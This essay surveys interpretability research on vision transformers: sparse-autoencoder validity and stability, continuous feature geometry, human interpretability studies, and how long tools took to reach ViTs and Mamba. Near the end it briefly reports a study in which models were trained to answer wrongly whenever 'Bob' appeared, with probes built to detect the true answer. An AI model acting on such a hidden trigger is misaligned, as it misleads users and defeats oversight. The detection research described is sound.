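Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features by training them on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible directions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, which many researchers would consider respectable. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones. The TopK SAE found 43%. In an easier version of the test, where every direction was equally common, it found 99.9%.

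They also trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs did about as well as normal ones on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. If random directions can pass a test, passing it is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

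The mildest handicap required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still point partly towards something it has learned, since up to 60% of its length can be perpendicular to its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't certify SAEs, which is a narrower claim than saying that SAEs learn nothing.

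The circuits in ViTs only partly avoid this criticism. They do so because they use TopK SAEs, which did best in the artificial test, and because switching off the graffiti feature had the predicted effect. But the random circuits in the faithfulness table contain trained features chosen at random, so they don't show how faithful a circuit would be if the features themselves had random directions.

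### Unstable dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can find different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B that differed only in their random starting values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that only 30% of the features appeared in both runs, and attributes part of the mismatch to a few extremely large activations, which different SAEs reconstruct with different features.

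In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, treating two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features were either in nearly every run or in almost none.

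Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team removed more of the unstable features to make up for their being active less often. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Their individual directions changed from run to run but lay in roughly the same subspace, so they were not just noise. Different SAEs seem to divide up the same region in different ways.

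Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several training runs and kept the most stable ones. The resulting SAEs were more reproducible and reconstructed activations about as well. A researcher could use the same approach to check a circuit in a ViT, but would have to train several SAEs for each layer.

An earlier remedy came from vision research. In 2025, Thomas Fel and others proposed archetypal SAEs, which build every direction from averages of real activations, and reported much more stable dictionaries. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the compared runs had all started from the same dictionary, so they agreed before training began. When they used different random starting points on a small language model, the average distance between dictionaries fell to about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal ones, where 0 means identical. The original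 evidence for stability therefore no longer supports the method, though they ran this training comparison on too few models to rule out a benefit elsewhere.

### Curves cut into lines

SAEs treat each feature as a single direction, but some properties vary continuously. The orientation of a curve, for example, goes round in a circle. A network could represent an angle θ with two coordinates, (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE might instead split the circle into 12 features, each covering 30 degrees, and a second SAE might split it at different points. Neither set would be wrong, but we couldn't learn anything about the network from the fact that there were 12 features.

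In its 2026 post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes three ways an SAE can represent a curved structure. It can split the structure into many small pieces, or capture it compactly with a few shared directions that work like coordinates. Real SAEs mostly do something in between, which Goodfire calls dilution. In one example, a feature for cold weather and another for extreme heat turned out to be opposite ends of a single temperature scale. The post is based on *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), in which Bhalla, Fel and colleagues consider this mixture a suboptimal way to recover continuous structures.

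Goodfire first responded by keeping the SAE and clustering its features afterwards by how their activity is related, then studying the space each cluster spans. A later paper from the company, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), changes the SAE itself. The modified SAE groups directions into blocks and allows only a few blocks to be active at once. It places no limit on the coordinates within an active block, so one block can represent a whole circle.

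On artificial data made of circles, spheres and similar shapes, this method recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The data matched the method's assumptions exactly, so this was a favourable test. The results on DINOv3, a recent ViT, are more informative. Blocks described its activations more compactly than single directions did, and used about three dimensions on average even when they were allowed 16.

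Fel and colleagues, who include Nick Cammarata from the original circuits project, also re-examined the curve detectors in InceptionV1. A single block responded to curves of every orientation, whereas each neuron and each of Gorton's features covered only a narrow range. They conclude that the separate detectors are slices of one continuous structure, and that the number of SAE features comes from the method rather than the network. On this view, Gorton's extra curve detectors were real signals, but not separate features that the circuits project had missed.

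The block's activity traced a more complex shape than a circle. As the angle of a curve went through a full turn, one part of the activity went through one cycle, another through two and a third through three. These parts accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The part with two cycles is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. Gorton's double-curve neuron, which responded to both left and right curves, may therefore reflect this part of a single structure instead of two separate features in superposition.

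The curve detectors in ViTs could be slices of a continuous structure too. The tuning-curve test can't distinguish slices of a circle from separate detectors, because both would produce features that together cover every angle.

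## How well people understand the units of each architecture

Researchers label neurons and train SAEs so that people can understand a network's parts. Since 2020, several groups have tested whether people understand these parts, usually by asking participants to predict which pictures will activate a unit. The tests started with InceptionV1 and later included ViTs, so the results bear on the common claim that transformers are harder to interpret than CNNs.

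### Choosing between two pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the basic task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). A participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it very weakly, and picks which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, should activate the channel more. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

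The nine pictures on each side were either photographs or feature visualizations made with the 2017 recipe. The researchers included photographs as a simple baseline, but participants chose correctly more often with them (92%) than with visualizations (82%). Participants who knew about CNNs did no better than those who didn't. The samples were small, with 10 participants in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

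Photographs have an advantage in this task because the new pictures are photographs too. If a channel responds to feathers, a participant can match one bird to another without working out that feathers matter. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether participants understood what activates a channel. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants picked the copy that activated the channel more.

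People were right 67% of the time with visualizations and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs or other kinds of example. Without any examples, they were right 60% of the time, perhaps because people assume that the main object in a picture matters most. The examples therefore improved accuracy by only about seven percentage points.

### Nine networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) ran Borowski's task on nine networks. Six were older CNN designs: InceptionV1, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50 and three versions of ResNet-50. The others were ViT-B/32, a CLIP model of the same design, and ConvNeXt-B, a more recent CNN. The researchers thought larger networks might be easier to understand, since more units reduce the need for superposition.

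The study tested 84 randomly chosen units per network and showed each to 30 people. It collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 participants, and 76,000 of the responses passed its quality checks.

People scored about 80% on every network when the examples were photographs. The ViTs and ConvNeXt did worse than InceptionV1, although ConvNeXt has 13 times as many parameters. A ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned pictures was also no easier to understand overall than one trained on about a million ImageNet pictures. The researchers conclude that none of size, training data or architecture makes units more interpretable, and that developers will have to aim for interpretability explicitly.

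They also suggest that modern networks sacrifice interpretability for accuracy, but their human data support this only weakly. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the researchers found none large enough to matter in practice.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not score feature visualizations for the ViTs. They rejected the method that Ghiasi and colleagues had developed for ViTs because it added so much noise that it amounted to a random search. When they reduced the noise, the pictures became unintelligible.

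### Guessing by elimination

Participants can sometimes solve Borowski's task without understanding the unit. If the nine weakly activating pictures all show corn, and one of the two new photographs does too, the participant can rule out that photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what activates it. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but they were 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

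In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is 26 points above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. However, ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points, compared with 46.4 for ViT-B/32. Each network achieved about 57% of its possible gain, so they are level by that measure.

### An automatic score for 835 networks

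Testing how well people understand every unit of InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) explored simulated versions of such tests. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants in Borowski's task with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look to people.

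For a new picture q, let D(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If q⁺ is the correct choice and q⁻ the wrong one, the probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(k · [D(q⁺) − D(q⁻)])

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and k is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. Suppose D is 0.3 for the correct picture and −0.1 for the wrong one. With k = 6, p is σ(2.4), or 0.92. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

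The score correlated with human results at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used it to predict which untested units in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 would be easiest and hardest. When they tested these units on 236 people, participants did much better on the easy ones, as predicted.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 at the top. Among the nine networks from the human study, the two ViTs and ConvNeXt had the lowest scores. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, but there were exceptions. The vision transformer EVA2-S scored 0.890 with an ImageNet accuracy of 85.7%, while InceptionV1 scored 0.908 with 69.2%.

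The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, so most of the differences between networks came from their worst units. Networks with low averages had more units that were close to unrecognizable. The four networks whose units varied most in score were ResMLP and gMixer models, which are neither CNNs nor ordinary transformers.

A low score can also mean that a unit responds to something complicated. Zimmermann and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 during training and found that its score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with complex ones. This may partly explain why InceptionV1, one of the less accurate networks, scores highest.

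The score also has the elimination problem, because D includes similarity to the weakly activating pictures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) avoids this by measuring how similar a unit's strongly activating pictures are to one another. It also found that ViTs are usually less interpretable than CNNs, but that wider and more accurate networks tend to have units with fewer meanings, the opposite of the trend across the 835 networks. The relationship between accuracy and interpretability therefore seems to depend on the measure.

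### Locating and naming features

In their main study, Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two pictures and tested SAE features instead of single units. They compared six ViTs. Two had learned from labelled pictures, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model's final representation. To make the features comparable, they used the same 559 ImageNet pictures for every model and selected the three features that mattered most for classifying each picture. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw a feature visualization made with MACO and nine photographs with heat maps showing where the feature was active, then did one of two tasks.

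In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on the clicked pixel's rank in the feature's heat map, and a pixel of average value scores 50. If 70% of pixels are below the average, a click on a pixel that ranks above 85% of the others is halfway from the average to the top, so it scores 75. This adjustment allows a fair comparison between compact and spread-out heat maps.

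In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A CLIP model measured how well each description matched the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active. Descriptions of unrelated features scored 0.19 on average. A language model measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The researchers collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed 13,400 of them, from 377 participants.

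| Model | Trained on | Locating | Match of description | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captioned pictures | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled pictures | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captioned pictures | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
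| DINOv2 | Unlabelled pictures | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately and agreed least about what they were.

The size of the gap depends partly on the method used to make the heat maps. When the researchers scored the same clicks against maps from another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The design may also favour the supervised models, because it uses features that matter for classifying ImageNet images, which is close to what those models learned to do.

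Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance, and concluded that the two are largely independent. But they tested only six models, which is too few to establish this. Even a correlation of −0.77, between how well descriptions matched and how well the models divided pictures into labelled regions, wasn't significant. The results are compatible with the negative trend across the 835 networks.

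How tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one area predicted the results much better, with a correlation of 0.91 with the locating score and 0.99 with the match of descriptions. DINOv3's training encourages local features, which may be why it did better than DINOv2. But models with concentrated features could differ in other ways, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues found no clear link between concentration and interpretability among single units within CNNs.

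### Recognizing a unit and understanding a computation

All these tests measure whether people can recognize what activates a unit or feature, mostly at its strongest. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder for two ResNets by taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and scores fell sharply. With feature visualizations as examples, a harder version brought scores close to chance. Someone who can recognize the pictures that activate a unit most strongly may therefore have little idea how it responds to most others.

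The tests also don't cover how the network computes a unit's activation or how later layers use it. A participant could correctly answer every question about a curve detector in InceptionV1 without knowing that it combines line detectors. None of the human studies includes a test comparable to the circuits project's replacement neurons.

This limitation matters more for ViTs because none of these tests measures whether people can predict where an attention head will attend or what information it will move. A perfect score on every MLP neuron would still leave the attention heads unexplained.

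### Whether transformers are harder to interpret

The evidence that single units are harder to understand in ViTs than in CNNs is weak. ViTs score lower on both automatic measures, but ConvNeXt, a CNN, scores similarly low on the measure that covers 835 networks. A trait that recent networks share, such as more complex features, could explain these low scores just as well as attention. In the human data, the difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 disappears or reverses after correcting for elimination.

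The choice of units may also have put the ViTs at a disadvantage. Zimmermann and colleagues say they took ViT units only from the MLP layers. But of the units from that study that they displayed in 2024, one comes from the output of an MLP layer and another from a normalization layer. Unlike the neurons inside an MLP layer, neither has a privileged basis, so some of the ViT units in the comparison may have had no clear meaning.

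Even less evidence supports the broader claim that transformers as a whole are harder to interpret. Participants in the 2025 study of circuits in three ViTs found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from studying individual neurons. SAEs can also help with CNNs. In one ResNet-50 layer, they raised the automatic score from 0.854 to as much as 0.922, though they made little difference in an InceptionV1 layer that already scored 0.912.

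Colin's study can't show whether people understand CNN or ViT units better because it includes no CNN. But it shows that training can make a large difference within one architecture, since locating scores ranged from 71.0 to 86.0 among ViTs of similar size. A fair comparison would need a CNN and a ViT trained on the same pictures to similar accuracy, with the same participants locating and naming SAE features from both.

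## How long the rebuilding took

Dosovitskiy and colleagues posted the ViT paper on 22 October 2020. Relevance maps for ViTs followed within eight weeks, but nearly five years passed before researchers traced circuits of features through a ViT. The comparable step took even longer on InceptionV1.

### Delays after the vision transformer

The table shows the time from the ViT paper to the first posted version of each later paper. Plain gradients and linear probes worked on transformers without changes, so they have no delay to measure.

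| Tool | Paper | First version | Delay | Earlier partial work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance maps | Chefer and colleagues | 17 December 2020 | 8 weeks | Attention rollout, no delay |
| Similarity between layers | Raghu and colleagues | August 2021 | 10 months | Simple correlations, 5 months |
| Automatic labels for neurons | *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* | January 2022 | 15 months | – |
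| Feature visualization of inner units | Ghiasi and colleagues | 13 December 2022 | 26 months | Pictures of output classes, 15 months |
| Curve detectors and feature circuits | *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | 23 September 2025 | 59 months | Test of a single attention head, 41 months |
| Cross-layer transcoders | A study of two CLIP models | April 2026 | 66 months | Attribution graphs for a vision-language model, 64 months |

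Several of these delays are shorter if earlier work is counted. By March 2021, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* had measured how similar the blocks of four ViTs were to one another, with ResNets for reference. It used Pearson correlation, which, unlike CKA, can't directly compare a ViT's layers with a ResNet's.

The delay for feature visualization was 14 to 26 months, depending on what counts. In *Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer*, Tumanyan, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2022) searched for a second picture that produced the same features as a real photograph. They wrote in January 2022 that nobody had tried this to understand a ViT. Optimizing the pixels directly gave poor results, as it does on CNNs, so they used an untrained CNN to generate the picture and optimized its weights instead. Ghiasi and colleagues published their pictures of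 output classes the same month. They noted that one older method could not run on ViTs because it relied on statistics stored in batch normalization layers, which ViTs lack. In October 2022, two months before the paper in the table, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) displayed the information carried by neurons and embeddings across a ViT's layers in *Vision Transformer Visualization*.

The earlier work on circuits is much more limited. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (March 2024), Joseph and Nanda replaced what one attention head in a ViT passed to the class token, and the model's answer changed from tabby cat to Border collie. This identifies a head that matters for the answer, but not the features it uses or the other components it works with.

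The 66-month figure for cross-layer transcoders is misleading, because the tool did not exist for most of that time. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced it in 2025, on an 18-layer language model, so it took only about a year to reach ViTs. Before that, in February 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applied a simpler kind of transcoder to Gemma 3, which accepts both pictures and text. Automatic circuit discovery took longer to reach ViTs, about three years. Conmy and colleagues published a method for language models in 2023, and *Seeing Through Circuits* followed with one for ViTs in 2026. Its method searches for the connections between components that a ViT needs to recognize a given class. It also found circuits behind typographic attacks, in which written words mislead CLIP.

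### InceptionV1 as a baseline

Szegedy and colleagues published InceptionV1 in September 2014, and the circuits project described its curve detectors 69 months later, in June 2020. By this count, the same work was ten months faster for transformers, at 59 months. Feature visualization was also faster for transformers. The method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed on InceptionV1 appeared 38 months after the network, compared with 26 months for ViTs.

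The starting point is debatable. The count for CNNs starts with InceptionV1, which came after many other CNNs, whereas the count for ViTs starts with the paper that established the design. Researchers in the circuits project also found curve detectors in AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Counting from AlexNet would lengthen the first period to about seven and a half years.

Rebuilding should have been much faster, because researchers had less to invent. The 2025 study of ViTs repeated a tuning-curve experiment that the circuits project had designed. Researchers had lacked a good way to find features in the residual stream. Sparse autoencoders provided one, but researchers first got them working on language models in 2023, and Gorton applied them to InceptionV1 only in June 2024. Measured from 2023, the delay for ViTs is about two years.

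The wait for SAEs can't explain the whole delay. Ghiasi and colleagues had produced recognizable pictures of a ViT's MLP neurons by December 2022. Researchers could have started reading the weights between those neurons then, as the circuits project had done in convolutional networks, even if attention made the task harder.

The two endpoints also differ in difficulty. In January 2021, 76 months after InceptionV1 was introduced, the circuits project replaced InceptionV1's curve detectors with neurons whose weights the researchers had set by rule. The 2025 study of ViTs did not attempt anything similar. ViTs will be 76 months old in February 2027, so it is too early to say which architecture's tools took longer to develop by this stricter standard.

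Researchers spent little of either period on the work. The study of InceptionV1's curve detectors took months, not years, and for most of the 69 months nobody was examining the network in that way. The length of each period therefore depends at least as much on when people started as on how hard the work was.

### The same count for language

Vaswani and colleagues posted the transformer paper in June 2017. Elhage and colleagues published the first paper of Anthropic's transformer circuits work in December 2021, 54 months later, which is close to the 59 months for ViTs. The gap is only 19 months if counted from May 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3.

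The shorter count is probably more informative about motivation. Olah moved to language because of the risks from very large models, and GPT-3 was the first widely known example. Before then, researchers had studied attention heads without tracing circuits through them.

The 2021 paper's work on tiny models was a much smaller achievement than finding a feature circuit in a full-size network. Language researchers produced attribution graphs, which are closer to what the 2025 study drew for ViTs, nearly eight years after the transformer was introduced and about six months before the ViT circuits. Vision researchers were therefore not far behind on this kind of circuit, and they benefited from tools that language researchers had spent several years developing.

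### Problems with the count

It is hard to tell whether a tool took long to rebuild because it was difficult or because few people worked on it. Attribution research in vision never stopped, and XAI4CV (2026), a workshop on explainable computer vision, held its fifth edition in June 2026. Relevance maps reached ViTs within weeks. Circuit research had only a handful of people, who turned to language, and it took nearly five years to reach ViTs. But relevance maps are also a simpler tool, so either explanation would account for their arriving first.

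The table measures the time to a first paper, and several rows still have no reliable tool. Chefer and colleagues needed only eight weeks, but comparisons published in 2024 still disagreed about which relevance method worked best on ViTs. Fel and colleagues released another feature visualization method in June 2023, six months after the paper in the table, and Zimmermann's team rejected the earlier method that year. SAEs also remain disputed. In October 2026, Ding and colleagues described mechanistic interpretability for ViTs as "still emerging".

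Transformer designs also kept changing while researchers rebuilt the tools. Ghiasi and colleagues' visualizations worked on windowed and hybrid designs as well as plain ViTs, so those designs did not add a separate delay. Grad-CAM's poor results on EfficientViT suggest that linear attention caused more trouble. The feature circuits of 2025 cover only plain ViTs.

State-space models such as Mamba, which process tokens in sequence, have since become another option for vision. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derived a mathematical link between Mamba and ordinary attention, which Mamba approximates with simpler matrices. Mamba's activation maps showed similar patterns to those from attention, but with more background noise. Training without labels, using the DINO method, made the maps clearer. A researcher may therefore be able to reuse a mapping method on the new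 architecture but still have to change the training to get a readable map.

### The return to vision

Joseph and Nanda's post is an early sign that circuit researchers were returning to images. It introduced Prisma, a software library that adapts TransformerLens to ViTs and CLIP. TransformerLens, a popular tool for language models, had been available since 2022. The project also released nine tiny ViTs for experiments and listed open problems. Joseph and Nanda wrote that research outside language "lags behind", but that many techniques carry over because ViTs and language models are both transformers.

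Their first results support this. They applied the final classifier to every patch token, as language researchers do with intermediate tokens. On a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labeled the cat's patches "cat" and the toilet's patches "toilet", although the ViT had been trained only to classify whole images. It labeled the middle of a green apple "bagel". They also found attention heads in the first layer that specialized in the corners or edges of the patch grid.

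Readers disagreed about whether the move was worthwhile. One commenter thought it odd to call work on other kinds of model crucial when mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. Another argued that images might be the better place to make progress, because impressive image models are much smaller than comparable language models. The same reader suspected that language makes interpretation look easier than it is, because researchers already have names for so many of its concepts. If so, even someone who cares only about language models has a reason to study image networks.

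In 2025, CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. In their Manifund proposal, *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, the organizers wrote that they knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a vision conference. They also wrote that most interpretability research was shifting to language and that the vision community was smaller. They attributed this to the closer connection between language research and safety, which fits Olah's reasons for leaving images. The proposal listed David Bau and Antonio Torralba, two of the researchers who developed network dissection, as confirmed speakers, and CVPR (2025) lists a talk on Prisma.

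Before the CVPR workshop, another vision conference, ECCV, had already listed mechanistic interpretability as a topic in a call for papers, *Explainable Computer Vision* (2024), along with attribution maps and concept discovery. The CVPR workshop was not mainly about ViTs. Its published proceedings, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), include a paper on generating medical images, and Bozoukov presented work on InceptionV1.

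The dates of later papers are better evidence of a revival. Ding and colleagues list six studies as closest to their own, which break ViTs and vision-language models into features or circuits. Five are from 2025 and one is from 2026. The studies they cite for breaking image representations down by patch, layer or attention head are all from 2024. One group's citations don't cover the whole field, but these suggest that researchers returned to this work at roughly the same time as the library and the workshop.

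### Transformer tools on recurrent networks

After a later change of architecture, researchers tested existing interpretability tools much sooner. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three tools on language models built from Mamba and RWKV. These are recurrent networks, which compress what they have read into a fixed-size state instead of attending to every earlier token. The paper appeared in April 2024, four months after Mamba and 11 months after RWKV.

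The first tool was steering with the difference between two average activations. Paulo and colleagues tested it on seven behaviours, such as refusing requests. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba and 0.2 on a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Some behaviours hardly changed on either model. They also developed a version that changes the recurrent state, and combining the two helped slightly, but by less than the sum of their separate effects.

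The second tool, the tuned lens, uses a linear map trained for each layer to turn that layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. The predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers, but Mamba's earliest layers returned the token the model had just read instead of predicting the next one. The researchers traced this to Mamba's use of the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

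For the third test, they trained models to answer wrongly whenever a prompt mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and applied them to hard questions that mentioned "Bob". The best probe identified the right answer with an AUC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. A related detector for unusual activations had a best score of 0.82 on Mamba and 0.85 on the transformer.

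Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools largely work "out-of-the-box", but they did not test circuit methods. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* applied them to Mamba in July 2024, seven months after the architecture appeared. It used a task about identifying a person in a sentence, whose circuit another group had already traced in GPT-2. The first circuit work therefore followed Mamba more than four years sooner than feature circuits followed ViTs, though a study of one task is a smaller project.

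Adapting these tools to Mamba was also easier than adapting the CNN tools to ViTs. Mamba still reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary and has a residual stream, which the tuned lens relies on. Familiarity with the tools probably helped too. Belrose had co-developed the tuned lens and the "Bob" experiment, and could try them on a new architecture as soon as good models were available. When ViTs appeared, nobody from the circuits project did the same with curve detectors.
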